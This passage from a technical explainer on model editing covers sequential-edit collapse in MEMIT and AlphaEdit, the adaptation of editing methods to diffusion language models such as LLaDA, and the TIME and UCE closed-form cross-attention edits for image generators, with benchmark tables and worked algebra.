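| Ignores earlier edits | Adds 1/2 | 5,000 | Grows linearly |
| Protects earlier keys | Adds 1/(t + 1) | 8.8 | Grows logarithmically |
| Matches the batch solution | Brings the total to t/(t + 1) | 0.9999 | Constant |

This is the worst case. It assumes that the gap never shrinks, but measuring it again after each edit would show that most of it had already closed. Real edits also have different keys. In practice, though, the gap may not shrink much if each search for a new memory value moves the output a similar distance from its current position.

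For real matrices, Liu and colleagues measure size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Let C_r and C_k be the largest allowed sizes of a gap and a key, m the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, and α a lower limit on how much the keys vary in any direction. The most that t edits can add to the norm is then

- C_r t / (2√m) if the rule ignores earlier edits,
- (C_r C_k / α)(1 + log t) if it protects earlier keys,
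- C_r C_k / α if it matches the batch solution.

The experiments showed the same ranking. Rules that ignored earlier edits typically failed after a few hundred edits, while those that protected earlier keys lasted for thousands. When MEMIT protected earlier keys, the norm shot up at around 6,000 edits, and accuracy on the film reviews fell sharply at the same point.

A logarithm grows too slowly to explain a sudden rise, though. Liu and colleagues reply that C_r and C_k can grow with the weights once a model is close to collapse. The bounds therefore describe the slow build-up better than the collapse, and they don't specify how large a change a model can tolerate.

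Other editors shrink or filter each update after computing it. Liu and colleagues tested four such methods, RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE, on a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits. The methods delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. The theory predicts this, because filtering an update doesn't change how fast its bound grows.

### Ten thousand edits without collapse

Liu and colleagues applied their batch-equivalent version of MEMIT to Qwen3-8B. The table gives the results in per cent, with general ability measured by MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

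| Test | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 |
| zsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 |

After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the model has not collapsed and efficacy is high, at 91.3%. But the new answer appears for only 49.0% of rewordings, and specificity is very low, at 8.8%.

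The specificity figure is low partly because this test is much harder than the original CounterFact test. It requires the expected answer to an unrelated prompt to be the model's top prediction, whereas the original only required the true object to be more probable than the new one. Editors that leave the weights of Llama 3 unchanged reach at most 21.6% on the same test, so even an undamaged model would score low.

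There is no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear how much of the low specificity the edits caused. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, specificity fell by about a fifth, which suggests slow but real damage. The weights also kept growing, by about a quarter in the lowest edited layer. This is consistent with the theory, since the weights can grow for a long time before they reach a constant upper bound.

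The results for Llama 3 are better. The next table compares a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit with editors that keep the original weights, after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Editor | How it stores new facts | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IKE | Examples in the prompt | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| GRACE | Stored vectors that replace internal ones | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
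| WISE | Separate memory module | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| MEMOIR | Memory with a different subset of weights for each edit | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | Changed weights | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

The advantage in generalisation is large, and specificity is close to the best score. The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative because Liu and colleagues trained and merged a new set of weights for each fact in turn. Fine-tuning scored zero on every measure after only 300 edits, but *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* had already identified training on one fact at a time as the reason such baselines do badly.

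Rounding errors can also make edits less effective. Updating both the weights and the inverse of A_t from their previous values lowered efficacy to 81.2% after 10,000 CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B. The only method that matched the batch result of 91.3% recomputed the total change from the original weights at every step. It keeps a running total of the keys and gaps and solves the batch problem again after each edit. Because it never builds on edited weights, it avoids the dangers of sequential editing.

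The more accurate method is slower. Liu and colleagues report that 10,000 edits to Llama 3 took 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but they timed the faster, less accurate method.

The exact match with batch editing also requires the keys and gaps to stay fixed. They do if the method edits one layer, or if it edits several layers without accounting for the effect of one on the next. The main experiments edited five or six layers, depending on the model, in this independent way. MEMIT's own procedure doesn't meet the requirement, because a change at layer 3 alters the keys at layer 4.

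Liu and colleagues compared two ways of setting that procedure's target vector on Qwen3-8B. The table shows efficacy and generalisation, in per cent, after 10,000 edits.

| Method | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: generalisation | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT, one batch | 92.1 | 50.1 | 91.3 | 85.9 |
| In sequence, targets from the original model | 89.7 | 48.2 | 88.8 | 83.7 |
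| In sequence, targets from the current model | 93.8 | 48.1 | 98.3 | 89.9 |

Losing the guarantee evidently does little harm here. When the targets came from the current model, sequential editing did better than batch editing on zsRE, perhaps because each target then reflected the earlier edits.

### What repeated edits distort

The size of the weights alone doesn't explain why a model stops working. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked at which directions the edits change. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

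W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the input along v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i and outputs the result along u_i. The dominant parts are those with the largest singular values.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt MLP matrices in Llama-3-8B using only the largest singular components, which together account for 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on four language tasks. Some of that performance may be due to chance, because the tasks have only two or three possible answers.

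They also added random changes of equal overall size to different parts of the matrices. Changing the dominant parts did serious damage, while changing the weakest parts had almost no effect. However, the dominant parts contain fewer directions, so each direction was changed more.

Finally, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability were stable at first, declined quickly after round 10 and were almost gone by round 20. By then, the dominant directions of the edited matrix were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

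It is less clear that this rotation causes the collapse, because the overall similarity between the original and edited dominant parts dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had been falling for some time. Growing weights could also produce the rotation, since the dominant directions will come from the accumulated change once it is large enough.

A better test is to protect the dominant directions and see whether the model still collapses. Zhang and colleagues built a filter called REVIVE, which writes each update in terms of the original u_i and v_j and deletes every component that involves a dominant input or output direction. REVIVE takes the directions to protect from the weight matrix, whereas AlphaEdit derives them from a sample of keys.

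With this filter, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 83.45% on zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3, while MEMIT without it degraded rapidly. This supports the spectral account, although deleting components also makes each update smaller, which could help on its own.

The result may not conflict with the finding that filters delay collapse by only a few hundred edits, because Zhang and colleagues inserted their facts in 100 batches of 100 and so changed the weights only 100 times, whereas Liu and colleagues changed them after every fact. Liu and colleagues also didn't test REVIVE, so it is unknown whether it would prevent collapse over 10,000 separate updates.

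## The same edits in language models that generate by diffusion

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce pictures instead of text, and they refine the whole output over many steps, whereas GPT writes from left to right. Masked diffusion language models also refine their output over many steps, but they produce text, so editing them shows how much the results of an edit depend on the way a model generates. Park and Jo edited such models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

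### Filling in masks

The model they studied most closely, LLaDA, comes from *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) and has 8 billion parameters. It starts from masks (special tokens that stand for missing words) instead of random noise.

In training, a program picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and replaces each token of a text with a mask with probability t. The model then predicts the missing tokens. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

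−(1 / tn) Σ log P(token i | partly masked text)

where the sum covers only the masked positions. Since a text has about tn masks, this is roughly the average loss per mask.

LLaDA is otherwise a fairly standard transformer, but *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) points out the important difference that each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

To complete "Lionel Messi plays for", the model starts with a row of masks after the prompt. At each step it predicts a token for every mask, keeps the most probable prediction and leaves the other positions masked. It might fill in "Inter" first and then predict "Miami" with "Inter" already visible, or it might fill in "Miami" first.

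### Adapting MEMIT

Park and Jo paired each diffusion model with a left-to-right model of the same size. The two main pairs were LLaDA with Llama-3-8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B. Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights, while LLaDA's developers trained their model from scratch. Three other pairs ranged from 355 million to 8 billion parameters.

MEMIT needed only a small change. Park and Jo added one mask to the end of the prompt for each token of the new answer, then searched for the memory value that made the model predict the whole answer from those masks. They read the memory key from the same input, because in a diffusion model the masks can affect the hidden state of the subject, which comes before them. The formula for the weight change stayed the same.

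They inserted 500 CounterFact facts in one batch and checked whether the new answer appeared in the generated text. Efficacy was 91% for LLaDA and 97% for Dream, compared with 99% for Llama and 100% for Qwen. These outputs were only as long as the longer of the old and new answers. When the diffusion models generated 8 to 32 tokens instead, efficacy fell to 82% to 86% for LLaDA and 93% to 95% for Dream.

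### Tracing finds the same region

Park and Jo traced facts by adding noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues had done, and measuring the probability of the answer at the first mask. They found the same two regions: an early one at the last subject token, mainly in the early-to-middle MLPs, and a late one where the model reads out its answer. A gradient-based method and a method that sets MLP outputs to zero also identified the early region.

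This is surprising because a subject's last token has no obvious special role in a diffusion model. Sharma and colleagues had suggested that Mamba and GPT both recall facts there because a left-to-right model can't identify the subject any earlier, but in LLaDA every subject token can attend to the whole prompt. Dream might have inherited the pattern from Qwen, but LLaDA can't have inherited it, so its result is the stronger evidence.

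However, the effect was weaker in the diffusion models. Among facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Recall therefore seems to be more spread out in the diffusion models.

Editing also worked best at the last subject token. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the choice of token mainly affected generalisation. In LLaDA, edits at the first and last subject tokens had similar efficacy (97.5% and 98.2%), but edits at the first scored 67.6% on rewordings, compared with 82.1% at the last.

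Guo and colleagues also found a role for attention. When they hid the subject with masks instead of noise, restoring eight early MLPs recovered 78% of the lost probability. Also restoring the first layer's attention output raised this to 94%. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the words of the relation in that layer, its attention kept 84% of its effect. The memory key in a diffusion model therefore seems to depend on how the prompt words the relation, whereas in GPT-2 it can't depend on words after the subject.

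Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) dispute in *TimeROME-DLM* that the important site is an early MLP. They traced LLaDA across its generation steps and found the strongest effects in the hidden states of layers 8 to 19, with much weaker effects for MLPs alone. But they averaged over only eight facts and restored one layer's MLP at a time, which had almost no effect in GPT-2 either, so their results may be compatible with an early MLP site.

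They tested only forgetting, not the insertion of new facts, so their editing results don't settle the matter. At the strongest setting, log-probability fell by 83 for the answers to be forgotten, but it also fell for the answers to be kept, by 54.

### Longer answers fail

CounterFact is a poor test of longer answers because about 98% of its answers are a single token with LLaDA's tokeniser, and a model fills in a single mask in one step. Park and Jo therefore took facts from KAMEL, a dataset with answers of many lengths, and replaced each answer with another of the same length from the same relation. They tested 200 facts at each length. The table shows efficacy in per cent.

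| Tokens in the answer | Llama-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 99 | 88 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 97 | 47 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 95 | 34 |

Both models in a pair were edited with the same facts, so the choice of facts can't explain the gap. The three other pairs showed the same pattern, with their diffusion models reaching between 13% and 52% efficacy on four-token answers.

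### How a correct token can undo the edit

Park and Jo's explanation is that the search for the memory value uses only fully masked answers, while generation passes through partly filled ones. For "Inter Miami", leaving out the penalty that protects other predictions, the search minimises

−log P(Inter | mask, mask) − log P(Miami | mask, mask)

But if the model fills in "Inter" first, it then needs a high value for

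P(Miami | Inter, mask)

This probability is not part of the loss. With "Inter" visible, the model could complete the name as "Inter Milan", a club it probably saw often in training. Left-to-right models avoid this problem because their loss includes the probability of "Miami" after "Inter", the same prediction they make when generating.

To test the explanation, Park and Jo took edits for which LLaDA predicted every token correctly when the whole answer was masked, then filled in the correct first token. At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% of two-token answers, 35% of three-token answers and 53% of four-token answers. The last figure is higher partly because three predictions could go wrong instead of one or two.

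The failed outputs look consistent with this. Between 60% and 74% of them had at least one correct token in the right place. When the new answer was "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", the model sometimes wrote "dance" or "trit".

However, another of Park and Jo's experiments suggests that partly filled answers cause only a minority of the failures. They had LLaDA fill in all the masks in a single step, so that no partly filled answer occurred. Efficacy was still only 40% for three tokens and 31% for four, compared with 33% and 27% when the model filled in one token at a time. Most of the longer edits were therefore already failing in the fully masked state, which the search had used.

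One possible reason is that the edit has to supply more of the answer in a diffusion model. A left-to-right model can use the word "Inter" when it predicts "Miami", whereas a diffusion model that starts with both words masked must predict them from the prompt and the edited memory.

### Adding partly filled answers to the search

The repair changes only the search for the memory value. At each step after the first, the program picks a random number of answer tokens, from none to all but one, and fills them in at random positions. If R is the set of filled positions, the search minimises

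Σ −log P(token i | tokens in R filled in, the rest masked)

over the positions i that are still masked. Because R changes at every step, the final value has to work for many different combinations.

The repair also uses more optimisation steps, four times as many for LLaDA and twice as many for Dream. For LLaDA, Park and Jo tested the extra steps without any partly filled answers. The table shows efficacy in per cent.

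| Tokens in the answer | LLaDA: original search | LLaDA: more steps only | LLaDA: full repair | Dream: original search | Dream: full repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60 | 64 | 87 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 33 | 44 | 76 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 27 | 39 | 73 | 34 | 80 |

For four-token answers in LLaDA, the extra steps account for 12 of the 46 points gained, and the partly filled answers account for the other 34. The Dream experiment had no control to separate these two effects, and its repair also allowed a larger change to the memory value, so the cause of its improvement is harder to identify.

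Filling in tokens at random positions worked better than always starting from the left, with efficacy of 76% versus 58.5% on three-token answers in LLaDA. The repaired edits also worked when LLaDA generated its answers in a different order. Efficacy on four-token answers stayed between 70% and 75% under five rules for choosing which mask to fill next.

The repair helped just as much when LLaDA filled in all the masks at once, raising efficacy from 40% to 78% for three tokens and from 31% to 72% for four. There were no partly filled answers in this case, so the repair can't have helped by preparing the edit for them. Its success is therefore weaker support for Park and Jo's explanation than it first appears. Perhaps the search finds a better value when it can learn some tokens with the others already in place.

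Park and Jo also applied the repair to two other editors. On four-token answers, AlphaEdit rose from 34% to 91% in LLaDA and from 46% to 84% in Dream. PMET improved less, from 57% to 67% in LLaDA and from 43% to 61% in Dream. Park and Jo suggest this is because PMET never writes its attention part into the weights. AlphaEdit's 91% is higher than MEMIT's 73% with the same kind of search, so some of MEMIT's remaining failures probably come from its weight update.

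### Rewordings, reversed questions and free answers

Generalisation remained a problem after the repair, with the new four-token answer appearing for only 36% of rewordings in LLaDA and 60% in Dream. Constrained fine-tuning generalised worse than the repaired MEMIT. On CounterFact in LLaDA, it reached 99% efficacy but only 28% generalisation, compared with 95% efficacy and 64% generalisation for the repaired MEMIT.

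Guo and colleagues found that the memory key depends on the wording of the relation, so an edit based on one sentence will miss some other wordings. They therefore also masked parts of the relation while searching for the value, and averaged the key over the masked versions. Under CounterFact's original, more lenient scoring, this raised the score on rewordings from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream.

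Diffusion models don't automatically overcome ROME's restriction to one direction, even though they can predict a subject from an object as easily as an object from a subject. On questions that give the new object and ask for the subject, LLaDA scored about 22% both before and after an ordinary edit. When Guo and colleagues added a second edit with the object as the key, the score rose to 42%, and masking parts of the relation raised it to 63%.

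ROME's formula helps to explain this. Reversed questions received only 0.08 of the full change with the ordinary edit, but 0.56 once the object had its own key. Prompts about neighbouring subjects received 0.03, which suggests that the edit has little effect on them.

Guo and colleagues also tested Park and Jo's repair on QAEdit questions that LLaDA had answered wrongly, this time with freely generated answers. They gave one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one. Adding the repair to their own method raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.43 on the prompts used for the edits and from 0.19 to 0.35 on reworded questions. The repair therefore helps outside KAMEL too, but the edits are still far from reliable.

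### Specificity and what remains untested

Park and Jo measured specificity by whether the model still generated the true object for neighbouring subjects. Before editing, LLaDA did this for only about 18% of prompts and Dream for about 17%, so the scores had little room to fall. After a batch of 2,000 edits, LLaDA still scored 17% to 18%, while Dream scored 28%. An edit can't preserve facts better than leaving the model alone, so Dream's rise suggests that the score also reflects how readily a model answers with a name.

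On six language tasks testing general ability, LLaDA averaged 76.3% before editing and between 76.0% and 77.2% afterwards. Dream averaged 70.5% before editing and between 68.0% and 72.3% afterwards. Neither model's average fell steadily as the batch grew from 500 to 2,000 facts.

These were all batch edits, so it is unknown whether diffusion models collapse after thousands of sequential edits. Park and Jo's controlled tests used answers of at most four tokens and gave the model exactly the right number of masks, which a user asking an ordinary question couldn't do. They also tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had already scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters.

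## TIME and UCE: closed-form edits to cross-attention in image models

Most of the work in editing a language model is searching for the memory value, but editing an image generator often doesn't require this search. If a model draws red roses for "a pack of roses" and blue ones for "a pack of blue roses", its internal response to the longer prompt can serve as the value that the shorter prompt should produce. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov used this idea in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to build TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing).

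TIME edits implicit assumptions, the features a model fills in when the prompt doesn't specify them. For example, roses come out red, and only 4% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for "A photo of a CEO" contained women. An edit needs a source prompt, which doesn't specify the feature, and a destination prompt, which does. An edit that makes roses blue should also affect "a field of roses", but the poppies in "a poppy field" should stay red.

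### Matching the tokens of two prompts

For every token in the source prompt, TIME takes the text encoder's vector, c_i, and pairs it with the vector for the same token in the destination prompt, c_i\*. It pairs "roses" with "roses" and "pack" with "pack". "Blue" appears only in the destination prompt, so TIME discards its vector. The colour still has an effect because the text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "roses" is different when "blue" is in the prompt.

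TIME edits W_k and W_v in each cross-attention layer in the same way, so W can stand for either. The edited matrix W' should give the source tokens the outputs that the destination tokens had before, without moving far from W. It minimises

Σ_i ‖W'c_i − Wc_i\*‖² + λ‖W' − W‖²

where the last term is λ times the sum of the squared changes to all the matrix's entries. The derivative with respect to W' is zero when

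Σ_i (W'c_i − Wc_i\*)c_iᵀ + λ(W' − W) = 0

and solving for W' gives

**W' = (λW + Σ_i Wc_i\*c_iᵀ)(λI + Σ_i c_ic_iᵀ)⁻¹**

The inverse always exists because λ is positive. No layer's solution depends on another's, so TIME can compute them all in parallel. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. Editing them took about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

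The method also adds three longer versions of each prompt pair, beginning "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of", and sums over the tokens of all four versions. This has much the same purpose as the random prefixes in ROME. On a validation set of eight edits, adding these versions raised generalisation from 60.2% to 67.8% and lowered specificity from 67.8% to 65.4%.

The penalty weight λ controls how far an edit spreads, but only very large changes to it have much effect. Raising λ from 0.01 to 100 lowered generalisation by less than three percentage points and raised specificity by about five. At λ = 100,000, generalisation fell to 33.1% and specificity rose to 74.5%.

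### The TIMED test

Orgad and colleagues also built TIMED, a dataset of 147 prompt pairs. One entry changes "A dog" into "A green dog". It includes five related prompts that should change too, such as "A puppy" and "A chihuahua", and five neighbours that should not, such as "A cat" and "A wolf".

They tested only the 104 entries for which the unedited model could already reliably draw the new feature when prompted for it. For each test prompt, they generated 24 images. They used CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and text similar vectors, to classify each image as a better match for the prompt with the new feature or the prompt without it. The table gives the percentage of images with the desired result.

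| Measure | Unedited model | Unedited model, new feature in the prompt | TIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | 10.5 | 98.1 | 88.1 |
| Generalisation | 12.3 | 94.7 | 69.0 |
| Specificity | 90.1 | does not apply | 68.3 |

TIME's edits usually work on the source prompt and often on related ones. However, they also affect neighbouring prompts, so an edit that makes dogs green also makes some cats green. After an edit, nearly a third of the images for neighbouring prompts look more like the edited version, compared with a tenth before.

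The scoring is lenient in the same way as CounterFact's, because the new feature only has to match the image better than the old one does. An image of a slightly greenish dog could pass. The choice of entries also favours TIME, which can't add a feature that the model is unable to draw. TIME's success correlated strongly (0.73) with how well the unedited model drew the destination prompts.

Inserting many edits at once made the spread worse. With 82 edits in a single computation, efficacy was 89% and generalisation 75%, but specificity was only 47%.

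### FID and CLIP score

To check for damage beyond an edited concept's neighbours, researchers usually generate images for thousands of everyday captions and report two further measures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes both as standard in the field.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a reference set, usually of real photographs. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a vector of features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices, then

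FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Means of 3 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 would give 4 + 1 = 5. Lower is better.

The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches its prompt, with higher scores indicating a better match. CLIP turns the image and the prompt into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. It is usually multiplied by 100 and averaged over many images.

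Orgad and colleagues divided 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, among the 104 edited models. FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.24 to 30.88. A single TIME edit therefore does little general damage. But neither measure reflects the 22-point loss in specificity, since few everyday captions involve the neighbours of any one edited concept.

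### UCE: a list of concepts to preserve

TIME's penalty resists changes in all directions equally, whether or not any concept lies in that direction. An edit that makes doctors female may therefore also affect teachers. UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced later in 2023, lets the user list the concepts that should stay the same. If E is the set of concepts to edit, with targets v_i\*, and P the set to preserve, UCE minimises

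Σ_{i in E} ‖W'c_i − v_i\*‖² + Σ_{j in P} ‖W'c_j − Wc_j‖²

The solution is

**W' = (Σ_E v_i\*c_iᵀ + Σ_P Wc_jc_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_ic_iᵀ + Σ_P c_jc_jᵀ)⁻¹**

For a concept with several tokens, such as an artist's name, UCE uses the vector of the last token. Like TIME, it edits W_k and W_v in the cross-attention layers, and the edit takes less than a minute.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole space of text vectors, which a short list can't do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add the coordinate directions, (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, to the vectors to preserve. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, writes this safeguard as a third term in the objective. In practice, UCE therefore keeps a general penalty like TIME's and adds a list to it.

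### The same formula as MEMIT

UCE's objective becomes MEMIT's if the edited text vectors are the columns of K, their targets the columns of V, and the preserved text vectors the columns of K₀. Subtracting W from UCE's solution then gives the weight change:

W' − W = (VKᵀ + WK₀K₀ᵀ)(KKᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ − W

= (VKᵀ − WKKᵀ)(KKᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

With R = V − WK and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, this is MEMIT's update, R Kᵀ(KKᵀ + C₀)⁻¹. Gandikota and colleagues assume in their derivation that the list covers most of the concepts the model knows, but this is unnecessary because the target for each preserved concept is by definition the matrix's current output.

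TIME follows from the same formula if the preserved vectors are only the coordinate directions, each with weight λ. The outer products of these directions with themselves sum to the identity matrix, so C₀ = λI. The methods differ only in which matrices they edit and what they put into the formula.

| Part of the formula | MEMIT | TIME | UCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited matrices W | Second MLP matrix in several layers | W_k and W_v in every cross-attention layer | W_k and W_v in the cross-attention layers |
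| Memory keys K | Inputs to W at the last token of each subject | Text vectors of the source prompt's tokens | Text vector of each concept's last token |
| Memory values V | Result of a search by gradient descent | W times the matching vectors from the destination prompt | W times a vector that depends on the purpose |
| Preservation C₀ | Weighted covariance of keys sampled from ordinary text | λI | Sum of ccᵀ over the listed concepts |

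The main difference from ROME and MEMIT is in the row on memory values. TIME takes the value from another prompt instead of searching for it, so the whole edit is closed-form, but it can only redirect a prompt to something the model can already generate.

Unlike ROME, TIME and UCE do not use causal tracing to choose which matrices to edit. Orgad and colleagues chose W_k and W_v because the outputs of these matrices depend only on the prompt. TIME edits them in every cross-attention layer, so it could work wherever the model stores the colour of roses. Its success is therefore even weaker evidence about where the model stores a fact than the success of a ROME edit at one layer.

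Most of these edits also concern how something looks. One can write "roses are blue" as a subject, a relation and an object, but TIMED doesn't test whether a model has learned facts such as who holds an office.

### The two-dimensional example with TIME and UCE

In the earlier example, W is the 2×2 identity matrix and the edit should send (1, 0) to (0, 1), so K = (1, 0) and R = (−1, 1). For TIME with λ = 1, KKᵀ + I has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so Kᵀ(KKᵀ + I)⁻¹ = (1/2, 0). Multiplying R by this row vector and adding W gives the edited matrix, which has rows (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1).

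If (1, 1) is the only concept UCE preserves, KKᵀ + C₀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then Kᵀ(KKᵀ + C₀)⁻¹ is (1, −1), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). ROME produced the same matrix because both methods satisfy the same two conditions exactly, and in two dimensions the outputs for two independent vectors determine the whole matrix.

| Method | Output for (1, 0), target (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (0, 1) |
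| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIME, λ = 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 3/2) | (0, 1) |
| UCE, (1, 1) preserved | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| UCE, (1, 1) and the coordinate directions preserved | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.8, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |

TIME moves the output for the edited vector only halfway to the target. It also changes the output for the related vector (1, 1), but leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged because (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited vector. UCE preserves the output for (1, 1) because that vector is on the list, but completely changes the output for (0, 1), which is not. The last row includes the safeguard that makes the inverse exist, with the same weight as the listed concept, which makes every output a compromise.

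Being on the list doesn't guarantee protection. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove this for an edit to a single concept c. If N = ccᵀ + C₀, the formula changes the output for any other vector p by

(cᵀN⁻¹p) / (cᵀN⁻¹c)

times the change for c itself. Least squares minimises the total error, so this fraction can be well above zero even for a preserved concept. For example, if (1, 1) and (0, 1) are both on the list, the output for (1, 1) still moves half as far as the output for (1, 0). Their own method and *ACE* (2025) restrict the edit to a null space to reduce this interference.

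### Erasing, moderating and debiasing

UCE uses the same formula for three purposes, with a different target for each.

| Purpose | Target v\* | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing | W times the vector of a more general concept | An artist's name gets the output for "art" |
| Moderating | W times the vector of an empty prompt | "Nudity" gets the output for no prompt at all |
| Debiasing | W(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …) | "Doctor" keeps its own vector c, shifted towards "male" or "female" |

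Erasing and moderating redirect a word in the prompt. The edit leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the model may still be able to draw the style. This is usually called "concept erasure", but the formula doesn't guarantee that the concept is removed from the model.

Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase ten objects, one at a time, without listing any concepts to preserve. A standard image classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%. It recognised the other nine objects in 79.8%, slightly more than before. With ESD-u, a fine-tuning method, the figures were 12.6% for the erased object and 63.2% for the others. UCE was less successful at moderating nudity. On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, it reduced the number containing nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u, although UCE changed ordinary images less.

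Only debiasing needs repeated edits, because the right size for each α isn't known in advance. The program generates test images, uses CLIP to estimate the share of men and women, and adjusts the α values accordingly. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired ratio, the program adds it to the list of preserved concepts, so later edits to other professions change it less.

Deviation from gender balance is 0 when half the people in the images are women and 1 when all are the same gender. Across 35 professions, it averaged 0.67 in the original model, 0.44 after TIME, 0.31 after TIME with a list of preserved concepts, and 0.22 after UCE. The list therefore accounts for more than half of UCE's advantage over TIME. These scores may make UCE look somewhat better than it is, because CLIP judged both the images used for tuning and those used for the final test.

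UCE can also shift a profession towards several attributes at once, for example to vary the race of the people shown. Gandikota and colleagues give example images but no measurements, because they consider automatic classification of race too error-prone.

### Erasing a thousand artists

"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" tests how far UCE scales on Stable Diffusion by erasing some of 1,000 artists in one computation and listing the rest as concepts to preserve. It then generates images for 30,000 MS-COCO captions and uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare each image with the one the original model generated from the same prompt and starting noise.

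| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to 100 artists erased, the model still draws good images that match their captions, but they differ increasingly from the images it drew before editing. LPIPS, which compares images pair by pair, rises steadily from the first erasure, while FID, which compares whole sets, barely changes. At 500 erasures, the model fails on everyday captions unrelated to the artists. The failure begins somewhere between 100 and 500, but the table has no entries in that range.

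The cause of the failure is less clear because the number of preserved artists falls as the number erased rises. In a separate experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists and varied how many others they preserved. Preserving 500 or more left almost no interference with other artists. The model with 500 erasures also preserved that many, so the number of erasures is probably the main cause of its failure.

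The UCE paper suggests that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. Another possible explanation comes from the algebra. If the edit maps 500 different text vectors to the output for "art", the edited matrix can no longer distinguish between them, and any caption whose vector lies partly in those directions also loses some of its content.

### Independent tests and newer generators

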